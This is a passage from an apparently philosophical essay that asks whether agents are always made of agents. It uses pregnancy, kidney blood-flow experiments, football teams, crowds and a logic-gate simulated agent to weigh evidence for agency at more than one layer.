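Late in pregnancy, a fetus regulates its own heartbeat, swallows, and moves independently of its mother. On the enactive view, it also has a stronger claim than the kidney to being an agent. The mother's heart depends on her kidneys, so the two belong to one self-maintaining network. Her heart doesn't depend on the fetus, although the fetus depends on it, so her body can count as the fetus's environment.

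The purposes of the mother and the fetus overlap but are not identical. Hormones from the placenta make the mother's tissues less sensitive to insulin, which leaves more sugar in her blood for the fetus. Her pancreas responds by making more insulin. This usually produces a balance that suits both, but sometimes it fails and the mother develops diabetes.

Pregnancy is good evidence that one self-maintaining system can exist inside another, but weaker evidence that an agent can have agents as parts. A tapeworm lives inside a person without being part of them, and it is debatable whether the fetus is part of the mother or only inside her. The mother was also an agent before the pregnancy, so her agency doesn't consist of the fetus's in the way a team's might consist of its players'.

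### Do agents always consist of agents?

The claim that there are agents at every layer combines two unreliable inferences: that a whole is an agent because its parts are, and that the parts are agents because the whole is.

A group of agents can itself be an agent, as a good football team or a well-run company is, but often it isn't. The people in a busy station are all agents, but the crowd usually isn't trying to achieve anything. The spins make inferences as a group but don't act as one. A committee whose members can veto any change may have no utility function, even though each member has one. In the simulations by Palacios and colleagues, the cells form a larger Markov blanket only because each cell already expects to play a role in one.

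An agent can have parts that aren't agents. Albantakis and colleagues built a simulated agent that catches blocks out of logic gates, and an AND gate doesn't pursue anything in any interesting sense. If every agent had agents as parts, there could also be no smallest agent. A cell would need to contain smaller agents, which would contain still smaller ones, and so on through its proteins and atoms. More plausibly, the series ends at some point with agents whose parts aren't agents.

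Each layer needs its own evidence of agency. Evidence that a human body is an agent, for example, doesn't settle whether its cells are agents, or vice versa.

### What would count against each side

We can collect such evidence by checking whose goals improve our predictions. Suppose we watch a footballer on ten occasions when passing would be best for the team. He passes six times and shoots the other four, when he is close to a personal scoring record. The team's goal predicts six of his choices, and adding his own goal predicts all ten. But his own goal isn't enough to predict that he and ten others will move up the pitch together when their captain signals; we also need the team's goal.

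A case like this counts against the view that only one layer can be an agent, because we need goals at two layers to predict what happens. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) say in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* that people can put their own goals ahead of the group's, whereas the larger system constrains what a cell or neuron can do much more tightly. If so, such cases will be harder to find inside a body than in a team.

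Being able to predict each part's behaviour fully from the whole's goals would count against the view that there are agents at several layers. If a cell always did what was best for the body, even when this harmed the cell, attributing goals to the cell would not help us predict its behaviour. The neutrophils that die while hunting bacteria come close to this, but we would also have to check how they behave when stopping would be better for the body.

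The whole can fail to qualify as an agent in the same way. If we can predict how a crowd leaves a stadium just from where each person wants to go, we don't need to attribute a goal to the crowd. But being predictable from its parts doesn't always rule a whole out. We can predict everything a simulated school does from the rules for individual fish, just as we can predict everything the simulated agent does from the gates. Attributing a goal to the whole can still be useful if it lets us predict nearly as well with far less information, as one direction of travel might for 64 fish.

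The informative cases are those in which steady blood flow is good for the kidney but bad for the body, such as haemorrhage. The kidneys of the bleeding piglets did not keep their blood flow steady, as we would expect if they served the body's needs rather than protecting their own supply. In the healthy dogs, though, nerve activity only narrowed the range of pressures over which the kidneys regulated their flow. A fixed reflex that the nerves can adjust would produce the same result, so although we could describe the kidney as giving way to the body only up to a point, the experiment gives no reason to treat it as a second agent.
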